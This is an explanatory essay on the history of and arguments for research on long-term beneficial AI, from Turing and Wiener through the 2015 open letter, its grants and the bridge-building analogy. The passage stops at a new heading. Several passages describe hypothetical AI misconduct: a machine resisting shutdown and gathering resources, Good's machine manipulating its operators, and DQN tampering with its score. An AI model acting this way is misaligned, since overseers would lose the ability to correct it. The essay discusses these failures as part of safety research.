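# Arguments for research on the long-term beneficial outcomes of AI

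## What the research is, and the first calls for it, 1951 to 2009

Research on the long-term beneficial outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how AI will affect society over decades, or once systems become far more capable, and how to make those effects good. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and a few other scientists raised the subject in the 1950s and 1960s, but few AI researchers worked on it for decades afterwards. A 2015 open letter signed by thousands of people turned it into a research programme. People have argued since then about whether the work came too early, whether it was too speculative, and whether AI researchers should concern themselves with it.

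### The claim and its three versions

Proponents of this research argue that AI researchers should study the long-term effects of succeeding, and how to make those effects good, as well as making systems more capable. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) called for work "not only on making AI more capable" but also on maximizing its benefit to society. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for this longer than almost anyone else in the field.

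People who agree with that sentence can mean quite different things. The most modest reading is that *someone* competent should do the research, such as economists, philosophers or a new institute. This needs only two premises, that the effects could be very large and that studying them now has some chance of improving them.

A stronger reading is that *AI researchers* should do this research. This requires another premise, either that they know things other people don't or that people who build a technology are responsible for what it does. Russell and colleagues take this view, calling it "the duty of AI researchers" to ensure that the future impact is beneficial.

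On the most demanding reading, the research should have *priority* over other work, such as making systems more capable or dealing with the harms of existing ones. Defending this takes more than pointing to the size of the stakes. One has to show that an hour or a dollar does more good on this problem than on the alternatives. Russell and colleagues ask only for "a modest investment". One can consistently want the research done and deny it priority, and a panel of leading AI researchers took roughly that position in 2009.

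### Terms

*Capability research* makes AI systems able to do more, whatever people use them for. It might, for example, teach a household robot to pick a lock. *Beneficial AI* has good effects on people and society. Capability alone doesn't ensure this, since a robot that can pick locks could help a burglar as well as a locked-out owner. *Robust AI* reliably does what its designers and users want, including in new conditions. A robust household robot would vacuum as carefully around a crawling baby as it did in the empty flat where it was tested.

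*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people want. Russell's example of failure, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), is a domestic robot that finds hungry children and an empty fridge and puts the cat in the oven. Another example, from the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over. The instruction should have been to keep the floor clean. *Preference learning*, one way to get closer to what people want, trains a system on human judgements of which behaviour is better. For example, an owner watches a robot lay the table in two ways and picks one.

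*Safety engineering* is the practice of finding the ways a system could fail and designing against them. For example, engineers design kettles to switch themselves off when they boil dry.

*Long-term research* is work on the effects of AI systems much more capable than those of the day, or on effects of AI that last for decades or longer. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid progress that would follow if AI systems improved AI systems, with each improved system helping to make a better one. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

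### Turing, Wiener and Good

The fear that machines will displace people is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, starts with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 predicted that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world and proposed destroying them all. The idea of studying the problem came later, from people who worked on computers and wanted them to succeed.

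Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, predicted that once machines began to think "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, quotes those lines and gives the reasoning he sees behind them. Intelligence gives people power over other species, and people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, so they will need to keep power forever over things more powerful than they are. Superior ability does not by itself explain why a machine would use it against anyone. Russell's explanation is that people give the machine objectives that they have specified badly. He believes Turing had this in mind, but the quoted lines do not mention it, and the idea owes much more to Wiener.

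Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it, so that people can always step in and correct it. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted the weights it gave to different features of a position according to which had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer, who had written every line of it but could not foresee its tactics.

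Wiener granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but they may do so only after it has finished its task. Control depends on feedback, so being able to stop a machine doesn't help someone who doesn't know it needs stopping. Wiener compared this with ataxia, a disorder in which patients' muscles work but they fall over because they lack information about where their limbs are. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, he wrote, the owner may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also described a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country doesn't survive.

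He concluded from this, in the sentence that later writers quote most, that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started need to make certain beforehand that the aim they give it is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it. Serious harm therefore requires both a badly chosen purpose and a machine that nobody can correct in time. The machine does not have to be cleverer than people; Wiener says that speed and precision at the task are enough. That makes his argument easier to accept than Turing's, though his evidence covers only part of it. The checkers program surprised its maker with its play, but its aim was still to win at checkers, as its maker wanted. Wiener's only examples of a wrong purpose were thought experiments and folk tales such as the sorcerer's apprentice, and the factory owner in his example could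 have avoided harm by checking the warehouse once a month.

Wiener also wrote that science moves so slowly that an individual scientist sees only a small part of where it is going, and that scientists need to continually re-examine the belief that their work serves good ends. He concluded that they should use their full imagination "to examine where the full use of our new modalities may lead us". This is close to saying that researchers themselves should study the long-run effects of their work.

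The British statistician Irving John Good described how machines might quickly overtake people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby could then be built at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

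The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

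The argument establishes that such machines could go on improving their successors, but not how fast, because each step might be much harder than the one before and the series would then slow down. Good had considered a ceiling on machine intelligence in 1962 and thought it unlikely, but gave little reason. The condition about docility is at least as important as the rest of the argument, and Good did little to develop it in 1965. Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, complained that Good had described the runaway improvement but not its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would not be humankind's tool at all.

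Good's 1965 paper opens with the statement that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he also returned several times to the question of what such machines would aim at. In 1959, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped to see the implications and safeguards thoroughly discussed by 1980. He argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to consider it. He also disputed the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off, arguing that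 it might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older ones with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine far too early. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. But his 1970 argument for study requires only that the chance of such a machine is not negligible and that its consequences would be very large.

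### Why the field mostly left the question alone

Some AI researchers thought about these issues, as Powell (2023) shows in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, a history based on previously unused archives. In June 1972 ten men, most of them machine intelligence researchers, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University organised the meeting, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, attended. The reading included a paper by Good on the ultraintelligent machine, but Powell says Michie left out other relevant work, including Wiener's article.

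The group produced a list of risks that is still relevant: loss of control because people cannot understand complex systems, loss of freedom as decisions pass from people to machines, aids for "political megalomaniacs", new techniques of surveillance and persuasion, and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. But McCarthy said that it was "too early to speculate", and the conclusion they all signed included no commitment to further work.

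Powell calls this reasoning disingenuous and attributes it to worries about funding and to the researchers' own politics. The charge of disingenuousness is well supported, since the same people were willing to speculate in a questionnaire about when machines would match adult intelligence and whether there was a serious risk of a takeover. Their motives are harder to establish from an archive, and a person can sincerely think that a danger can be identified but that it is too early to do anything about it.

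The question appeared in the standard textbook about two decades later. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in the mid-1990s, has a section titled "What if we do succeed?" Russell told Quanta Magazine that he included it because people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much", probably because success seemed too far away. Students met the question in their first course, but it did not become a line of research. In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most people in the field were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances in AI.

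Russell described that workshop to the charity evaluator GiveWell and explained the indifference of his colleagues. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014) lists his reasons. Some thought the topic less than serious because harm from advanced machines was a theme of science fiction and of a fringe that usually lacked technical credentials. Others heard talk of risk as a technophobic attack on the field. Most were busy with near-term problems, and abstract long-term questions would take time from those. The community was also large and scattered, with no single body to set guidelines. Russell considered the key obstacle to be the lack of a technical framework for studying the question rigorously.

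These reasons come from GiveWell's notes of Russell's impressions, and he was not neutral. They vary considerably in strength. The topic's embarrassing company, or the fact that it sounds like an attack, may explain why people avoid it but has no bearing on whether the research is worth doing. The time it would take is a real argument, mainly against giving the research priority. The lack of a framework is the most serious objection, because without one even a willing researcher would not know where to start. It is also partly circular, since no framework will appear while nobody works on the problem. To get past this, Russell proposed a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers, then a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results, and only then an approach to the government agencies that fund science.

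### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including mainstream researchers such as Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz and Andrew Ng. Their brief from AAAI explicitly included the prospect of machines that reach human-level abilities or surpass human intelligence.

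One subgroup studied the pace and control of AI, another the shorter-term challenges, and a third ethics and law. After some months of email and telephone calls, the subgroups met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009) cautioned in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the parallel was limited, because the biologists had faced sudden advances and had recently observed a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

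The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on pace and control suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Yet its members also shared a sense that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some wanted work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to find out how likely the different kinds were. The chairs added that AI scientists would ensure the best outcomes by working as a community on the consequences for society.

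The panel supported the research as work for AI researchers but did not make the long-term part its first priority. Sceptics can reasonably support such research, because studying whether a danger exists is useful to people who doubt it, and methods for checking what a complex program might do are useful whether or not machines ever surpass humans.

In GiveWell's notes, Russell summarises the panel differently, saying its main finding was that powerful AI lay "too far in the future" for anyone to worry about yet. The interim report does not support this. The reason the panel gave was that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and the closest it came to arguing that they were far off was the chairs' remark about disappointing progress. Russell's summary also omits the call for more research, which he and his co-authors later quoted in full beside the scepticism. It does reflect the panel's practical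 advice, which was to attend to nearer-term matters. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled the mood as favouring "careful study but no high urgency for immediate action", which fits the report better.

Someone who thinks a danger is distant should grow more concerned as the years pass and the technology improves, but someone who thinks it is unlikely needs a better argument or new evidence that it could happen.

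In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the study back to the panel's year of work. Selman reported a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers and attributed it mainly to machine perception, which was "starting to work (finally!)".

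## The case made in the 2015 open letter

By the end of 2014 the long-term future of AI was in the news. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, about what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. It became a bestseller, and according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), both Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, endorsed it. In one example from the book, which Russell described to Quanta Magazine, someone tells a very capable machine to make paperclips, and it turns the whole planet into a junkyard of them. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that nobody stops the machine in time. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were publicly warning about AI, but the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) that such talk added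 "a layer of religious thinking" to what should be a technical field.

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on economics, on law and ethics, on how and when people might create human-level AI, and on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. The organisers, who included Russell, Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company, kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. A week later the institute published an open letter that Russell had drafted. More than 8,000 people signed it, including Hawking, Musk and three pioneers of modern machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Russell and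 colleagues explained the reasoning behind the letter in their paper on research priorities, which *AI Magazine* printed at the end of the year.

### The argument for beneficial AI

The letter is short and mild. In it, Russell and colleagues recommend "expanded research" to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial. They do not mention superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or human extinction. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, was looking for common ground between people who considered superintelligence an existential risk and people such as Oren Etzioni, who thought press coverage of the risks was unfair to the field. People from both groups signed, so the 8,000 signatures are good evidence of wide support for research on making AI beneficial, but they don't show how many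 signatories were worried about superintelligence.

The argument in the paper has four premises, though Russell and colleagues do not number them:

1. Human intelligence produced everything that civilisation has to offer, so tools that magnify it could bring very large benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty.
2. AI is progressing steadily, and the progress pays for itself. Once a technique is good enough to sell, even small improvements are worth large sums, and this attracts more investment.
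3. Capability alone does not make AI beneficial. The field has mostly developed techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose.
4. Researchers can start useful work on the benefits and the pitfalls now.

They conclude that AI researchers should work on making AI beneficial as well as on making it more capable.

The first premise is somewhat overstated. Eradicating smallpox took intelligence, but it also took money, cooperative governments and people to carry the vaccine from village to village. Still, the argument works if a shortage of intelligence often holds people back, which is hard to deny.

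AI's history counts against the second premise, that companies will pay for more capable AI without any encouragement. Lanier described the same cycle in reverse: every few years people promise too much for AI, the products disappoint, funding falls and start-ups crash. Even if the premise is true, one might expect companies to pay for beneficial AI too, because customers want machines that do what they are told. Russell partly agrees. He told Quanta Magazine that there was "a huge economic incentive to get it right", since people would stop buying domestic robots after one or two had cooked the cat.

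That incentive applies to faults that buyers notice and care about. It is much weaker for harm to people other than the buyer, harm that takes years to appear, and faults in systems more capable than any yet on sale. So the third premise matters most for the research furthest from the market.

### The research programme

Most of the paper lists things to study, and this list is the evidence for the fourth premise. The short-term part begins with economics. Russell and colleagues wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, studies of policies such as retraining and a basic income, and better measures than GDP per head, which may miss much of automation's benefits and harms to people. They also asked what makes a society flourish when many people don't need to work, and suggested studying cases from ancient aristocrats to present-day citizens of Qatar.

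The legal and ethical questions include privacy, whether governments should ban autonomous weapons, and who is liable for accidents. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths instead of receiving thanks for the lives saved.

The computer science comes under four headings: verification, validity, security and control. *Verification* means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Programmers had already verified seL4, the core of an operating system, giving a strong guarantee against crashes. Verifying a robot is harder because its designer only partly knows the surroundings it will act in. The designer may have to settle for proving that the robot acts correctly given what it knows. A robot that learns is harder still to verify. Mathematicians have guarantees for some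 learning programs, but mostly in unrealistically simple settings, and even then the programs need prohibitively large amounts of data.

*Validity* is about whether the specification is right. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a robot vacuum cleaner, φ might be that all the dirt is dry, and ψ that the robot cleans up as much dirt as possible. If some of the dirt is wet, φ is false and the proof guarantees nothing. If φ is true, the robot can still satisfy ψ by repeatedly dumping and collecting the same dirt. More verification would not reveal the mistake in ψ, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

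*Security* means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system, such as a burglar who wants to look through the vacuum cleaner's camera. *Control* means that people can still correct a system after it has started. For example, an owner who finds the robot tipping dust onto the rug needs a working off switch. Russell and colleagues proposed research on how a self-driving car should hand control to its driver and take it back.

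The long-term part applies the same four headings to systems that could learn as broadly as people and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Verification then has to deal with machines that rewrite themselves. Suppose a machine is allowed to replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine has no obvious way to prove the safety of a successor that reasons by the same rules.

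The difficulty with validity is that nobody can write down everything people value. Even translating the law literally into a machine's goals was far beyond anyone's ability, and the result would have worked badly because legislators assume that sensible people will interpret what they write. Russell and colleagues therefore suggest that machines could learn values by *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system infers people's goals from what they do. In Quanta Magazine, Russell gives the example of a robot that sees its owner get out of bed, make coffee, and become happier after drinking it. The robot should learn from this that coffee matters to its owner in the morning.

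Learning from a score has a different weakness, which Russell illustrated with DQN, a DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games. He said it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of raising the score, because it can act only inside the game. If it had a robot arm, however, it might reach into the console and alter the score directly.

For security, Russell and colleagues propose "containers" for systems whose behaviour might be harmful in the open. Wiener worried that people might not notice in time that something was wrong with a machine. In discussing control, Russell and colleagues add that a machine that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't complete the task once it is off. It has a similar reason to acquire resources, which are useful for almost any task. Researchers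 call a system *corrigible* if it does not resist being shut down or changed, and the paper suggests looking for designs that have this property.

Much of this programme would be worth doing even if nobody ever built a machine that could outthink people. For example, drivers need to be able to take over safely from self-driving cars. But proofs about machines that rewrite themselves and ways to contain very capable systems would be of little use without such machines, so this work needs further arguments, and Russell and colleagues offer two.

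### The insurance argument

They say the chance of building such machines does not have to be high to justify a modest investment in research. It only has to be "non-negligible", just as it makes sense to insure a house that will probably never burn down.

One can write this as an inequality. Fund the research if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of the harm, r is the share of that risk that the research removes, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the research. Purely as an illustration, suppose that p is 1%, r is 1% and L is $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Then the research is worth up to $10 billion.

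The comparison with a house fire hides two things. The first is that p, the chance of harm, is the chance that AI researchers succeed multiplied by the chance that success goes badly. If these were 20% and 5%, p would be 1%. Russell and colleagues call the chance of success non-negligible. Someone who is confident that very capable machines are coming, but also that their makers will easily keep them under control, could accept everything the paper says about that chance and still think p is tiny.

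The other, more serious one concerns r. When an insured house burns down, the insurer pays whether or not anyone understands fire, so r is in effect close to 100% and is written into the contract. Funding research is more like paying an inventor to develop the first smoke alarm, with no guarantee of success.

Research removes a risk only if four conditions hold: the problem has a solution, researchers find it before anyone builds the machines it is for, the builders use it, and nobody would have found it in time without the extra money. If each condition has a one in ten chance of holding, given the ones before it, r is one in ten thousand. With the same p and L, the research is then worth $100 million instead of $10 billion. If r is one in a billion, it is worth $1,000.

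Actuaries can estimate how often houses burn down from records of past fires, but nobody has comparable records for estimating r. Open Philanthropy, which helped to pay for the research after the letter, thought the most significant risk to its grant was that the research "may simply turn out not to contribute usefully". It thought the same risk applied to the whole field at the time. In principle, r could also be negative. Open Philanthropy saw some risk that any work on the subject would draw attention to it and provoke counterproductive regulation, although on balance it expected the opposite.

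The comparison with home insurance gives weaker support than it seems to for spending more than p × r × L to avoid a catastrophe. Most people sensibly pay more for home insurance over the years than they can expect to get back, because losing a house would ruin them, and society might apply the same reasoning to a catastrophe. But insurance pays for a new house after a fire, whereas if the research fails, society suffers the catastrophe and has also spent the money.

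The inequality compares funding the research only with doing nothing, so it can't show that the research should come before other good causes. It also holds for any p and r above zero if L is large enough, which gives rise to the objection from tiny probabilities. But the argument is hard to reject when the loss is finite and the sums spent are small. On the illustrative figures, $7 million of research, about the total of the first grants, pays for itself if it removes seven millionths of the risk. To reject that spending, a sceptic has to believe that p is far below 1%, that the loss would be much smaller, or that the research would achieve practically nothing.

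### Rutherford's "moonshine"

The second argument is that nobody can safely call the chance negligible. Russell and colleagues point to the record of such denials. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, arguably the greatest nuclear physicist of the time, called nuclear energy "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

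Rutherford's mistake looks more reasonable in context. According to a cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), he told the British Association on 11 September that experiments had disproved the hope of releasing "the mighty energy of nature" by splitting atoms. In another version of his remarks, he was talking only about the methods and knowledge that physicists had at that point. He had good reasons for that narrower claim. As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, physicists were bombarding atoms with positively charged particles, which the positively charged nucleus repels, and even fast ones scored a direct hit only about once in a million tries. Albert Einstein compared it to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, and Niels Bohr was doubtful too. Rutherford also took the prospect of releasing the energy seriously. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*,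 he feared that someone might do so before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace.

Szilard's idea was to use neutrons, which have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. But he didn't know of any such element. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that people dispute exactly when Szilard had the idea, and that nobody discovered nuclear fission, the reaction that makes it work, until late 1938. The patent Szilard applied for in 1934 mostly describes a device that would not have worked. Wellerstein thinks it would have been completely reasonable to dismiss it then.

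So it is a stretch to say that Szilard refuted Rutherford overnight. The example still has some force, because it shows that an expert can rule out today's methods for reaching a goal without showing that the goal is far away. Rutherford was right about every method he knew, but he was wrong about what would happen because the answer came from a discovery that nobody had yet made. Nine years after his remark, Enrico Fermi had a self-sustaining reactor running under a grandstand in Chicago, as Wattenberg (1993) recalls in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*.

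Some arguments about AI have the same form. In an essay on the future of robotics and AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that biologists had known the complete wiring of a worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, yet a project to simulate the worm was not even halfway done. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons, so he suggested that people hoping to upload themselves into a simulation would have to wait a couple of centuries. This is a good argument about simulating brains, but it doesn't apply to machines that work in some other way.

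Still, two anecdotes don't show how often scientists are wrong when they say something can't be done. People remember the denials that turned out to be wrong, but they don't collect the correct ones, such as those of the many scientists who said a perpetual motion machine would not work. In AI, many of the best-known mistakes were overly optimistic predictions. Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. Lanier recalls that researchers spent three decades trying to translate between languages with two dictionaries and a neat algorithm. They failed, so people who doubted during those decades that machine translation was close were right. Usable translation came only after researchers at IBM and elsewhere switched in the 1990s to matching phrases against huge collections of existing translations.

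These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but a weaker reason to call the chance of human-level AI negligible, since a prediction that fails for one decade may come true in a later one. The two kinds of mistake suggest that experts are bad at forecasting technology in either direction, and someone who believes that should spread their expectations widely. Giving human-level AI less than a 1% chance over the next several decades would be hard to reconcile with that uncertainty. According to Futurism's *What is AI?*, most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that it would arrive before 2060. Attendees at a conference on the future of AI are not a neutral sample, but the sample would have to be very biased to make an estimate of a few per cent unreasonable.

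"Negligible" is also an imprecise word. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, recounts that Fermi said "Nuts!" when asked about Szilard's chain reaction, then explained that he meant it was a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi objected that this was not remote.

This supports only the first half of p, the chance that such machines will exist. We can't infer from Rutherford's error whether they would do harm. Szilard's story is relevant to r, however. Wellerstein thinks Szilard's early work, though wrong in most of its details, gave him a framework for thinking about fission, so he had no catching up to do when other scientists discovered it. Research can therefore be useful before the key discovery, although one success can't show how often this happens.

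### The grants that followed

Soon after the letter, on 15 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced that Musk had given $10 million for a research programme that the Future of Life Institute would run (CSER, 2015). Most of the money was for technical research on AI, and the rest was for related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk explained his donation by saying that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them.

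Nearly 300 teams applied. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that the institute announced awards of about $7 million to 37 of them on 1 July and kept $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the first-round total as $6.5 million. Musk's gift provided $6 million for this round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because the gift would not cover all the good proposals, and this moved about eight of the 37 projects above the cut-off.

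The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Most awards were far smaller, and many projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. Open Philanthropy later gave $5,555,550 over five years to a centre for AI safety that Russell leads at Berkeley. By 2026, a programme run by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had increased its total support for alignment research to £27 million.

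The projects followed the paper's programme fairly closely. For verification, Alex Aiken proposed keeping mathematical proofs of correctness alongside the code of AI systems. Three projects were about learning what people prefer by watching them. Existing methods assumed that people always choose what is best for them, so a system using them might conclude that a student who puts off revising would rather watch videos than pass the exam. Owain Evans's team therefore wanted methods that could allow for procrastination and impulse.

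Under the heading of control, Paul Christiano planned to study systems that do what their human operator would have done if involved. Such a system might be nearly as safe as having a person make every decision, and much cheaper, if it predicts the person correctly. Benja Fallenstein's team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that works on superintelligence, planned to build toy models of corrigible machines. The team compared these to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 toy model of a multistage rocket, which he wrote down long before anyone built one. Tom Dietterich's project was on systems that notice situations their designers did not anticipate, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help.

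Other grants paid for work on the economic effects of AI, on legal liability for what autonomous systems do, and on human control of weapons. Owen Cotton-Barratt received one to model how much good additional funding for AI safety would do, depending on when human-level AI arrives and what kind of system it is. He was trying to estimate something close to r.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the breadth of the projects but noticed that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were too small to justify the long applications. It thought this might be part of the reason the awards included relatively little on the newest topics, such as deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks and was the method behind DQN. When it reviewed the grants in 2017, it found mixed results and had become more worried that some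 researchers would describe work they were going to do anyway as AI safety.

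## The comparison with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Russell hoped that a label such as "AI safety" would eventually become unnecessary. In July 2015 he told the journal *Science* that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, but "just call it building bridges". The remark probably first appeared in print in that interview, Russell and Bohannon's *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015). Russell had made a similar point about nuclear fusion in late 2014, in a reply to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. Fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as part of their job, and he thought AI researchers should treat alignment the same way.

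Russell was describing what he wanted AI to become. He said that people needed a phrase like "beneficial AI" for the moment, but would eventually just say "AI". Quoted alone, the sentence about bridges sounds more like a description of how engineers already work, and much of the later argument comes from that difference.

Pushmeet Kohli, who led a DeepMind team working on safe and robust machine learning, took a similar view in the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). When the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that bridge builders have no separate staff who specialise in keeping bridges from falling down, Kohli agreed. Kohli himself compared safety work, which he said many people see as a tax, to a seatbelt, which makes a driver more likely to complete a trip round the world. If each kilometre carries a one in a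 million chance of a serious crash, the risk is negligible on a drive to the corner shop but about 4% over the 40,000 kilometres of a trip round the world.

### What the remark claims

The remark contains three claims, about what competence means, when to work on safety, and who should do it. People can accept any of these without the others.

The claim about competence is that an AI system that pursues a bad objective is bad AI, however cleverly it pursues it, just as a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell complained that AI researchers judge a system by how well it maximises whatever objective they give it. If the results are terrible, they blame the objective rather than the system. Nobody would accept that excuse from a person, he wrote, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how to get it.

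The comparison is convincing for failures that defeat a product's purpose, but less so for harm to other people. Nobody wants a bridge that collapses, because it can't carry traffic. But a car that pollutes a city's air can still be excellent for its owner, and manufacturers sold such cars for most of a century. American cars got catalytic converters in the mid-1970s because the Clean Air Act of 1970 left manufacturers little choice. Even if we call the earlier cars incompetent engineering, someone has to work out what competence should include, and the companies selling the cars had little desire to do that.

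The claim about timing is that safety should be part of the design rather than a later repair. Kohli's team tried to find faults before release. They used each of a trained network's answers to choose the next question, rather than working through a fixed list, to search for the worst answer it could give. They also tried to prove facts about its answers to whole ranges of questions at once. Kohli explained that a room contains infinitely many points, but the equations for its walls, floor and ceiling are enough to bound them all.

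The seatbelt is an awkward example here because it was a later repair. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, after people had been buying cars for about seventy years. Repairs can work well when the early failures are small and easy to see. London's Millennium Bridge swayed so much under pedestrians when it opened in June 2000 that the authorities closed it after two days. Engineers added dampers, and it reopened in 2002.

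The remark makes the builders responsible for doing the work. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, complained in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that AI developers ignore this standard. A civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge, he said, won't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". The roboticist Alan Winfield asked people to imagine "move fast and break things" as a motto for the railways. Both had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

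Bridge builders share responsibility for safety with inspectors. After the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia collapsed in 1967, killing 46 people, the United States set up a national inspection programme, whose inspectors look full time for bridges that might fall down. So Russell's remark isn't literally true, and a field can treat safety as everyone's job while also employing specialists. Bensinger's *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* reproduces Wiblin's later summary of Kohli's view, which is that everyone in machine learning needs to give these problems some attention, which blurs the line between safety research and the rest of the field. That view is compatible with a few people working on the problems full time.

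### Pinker turns the remark round

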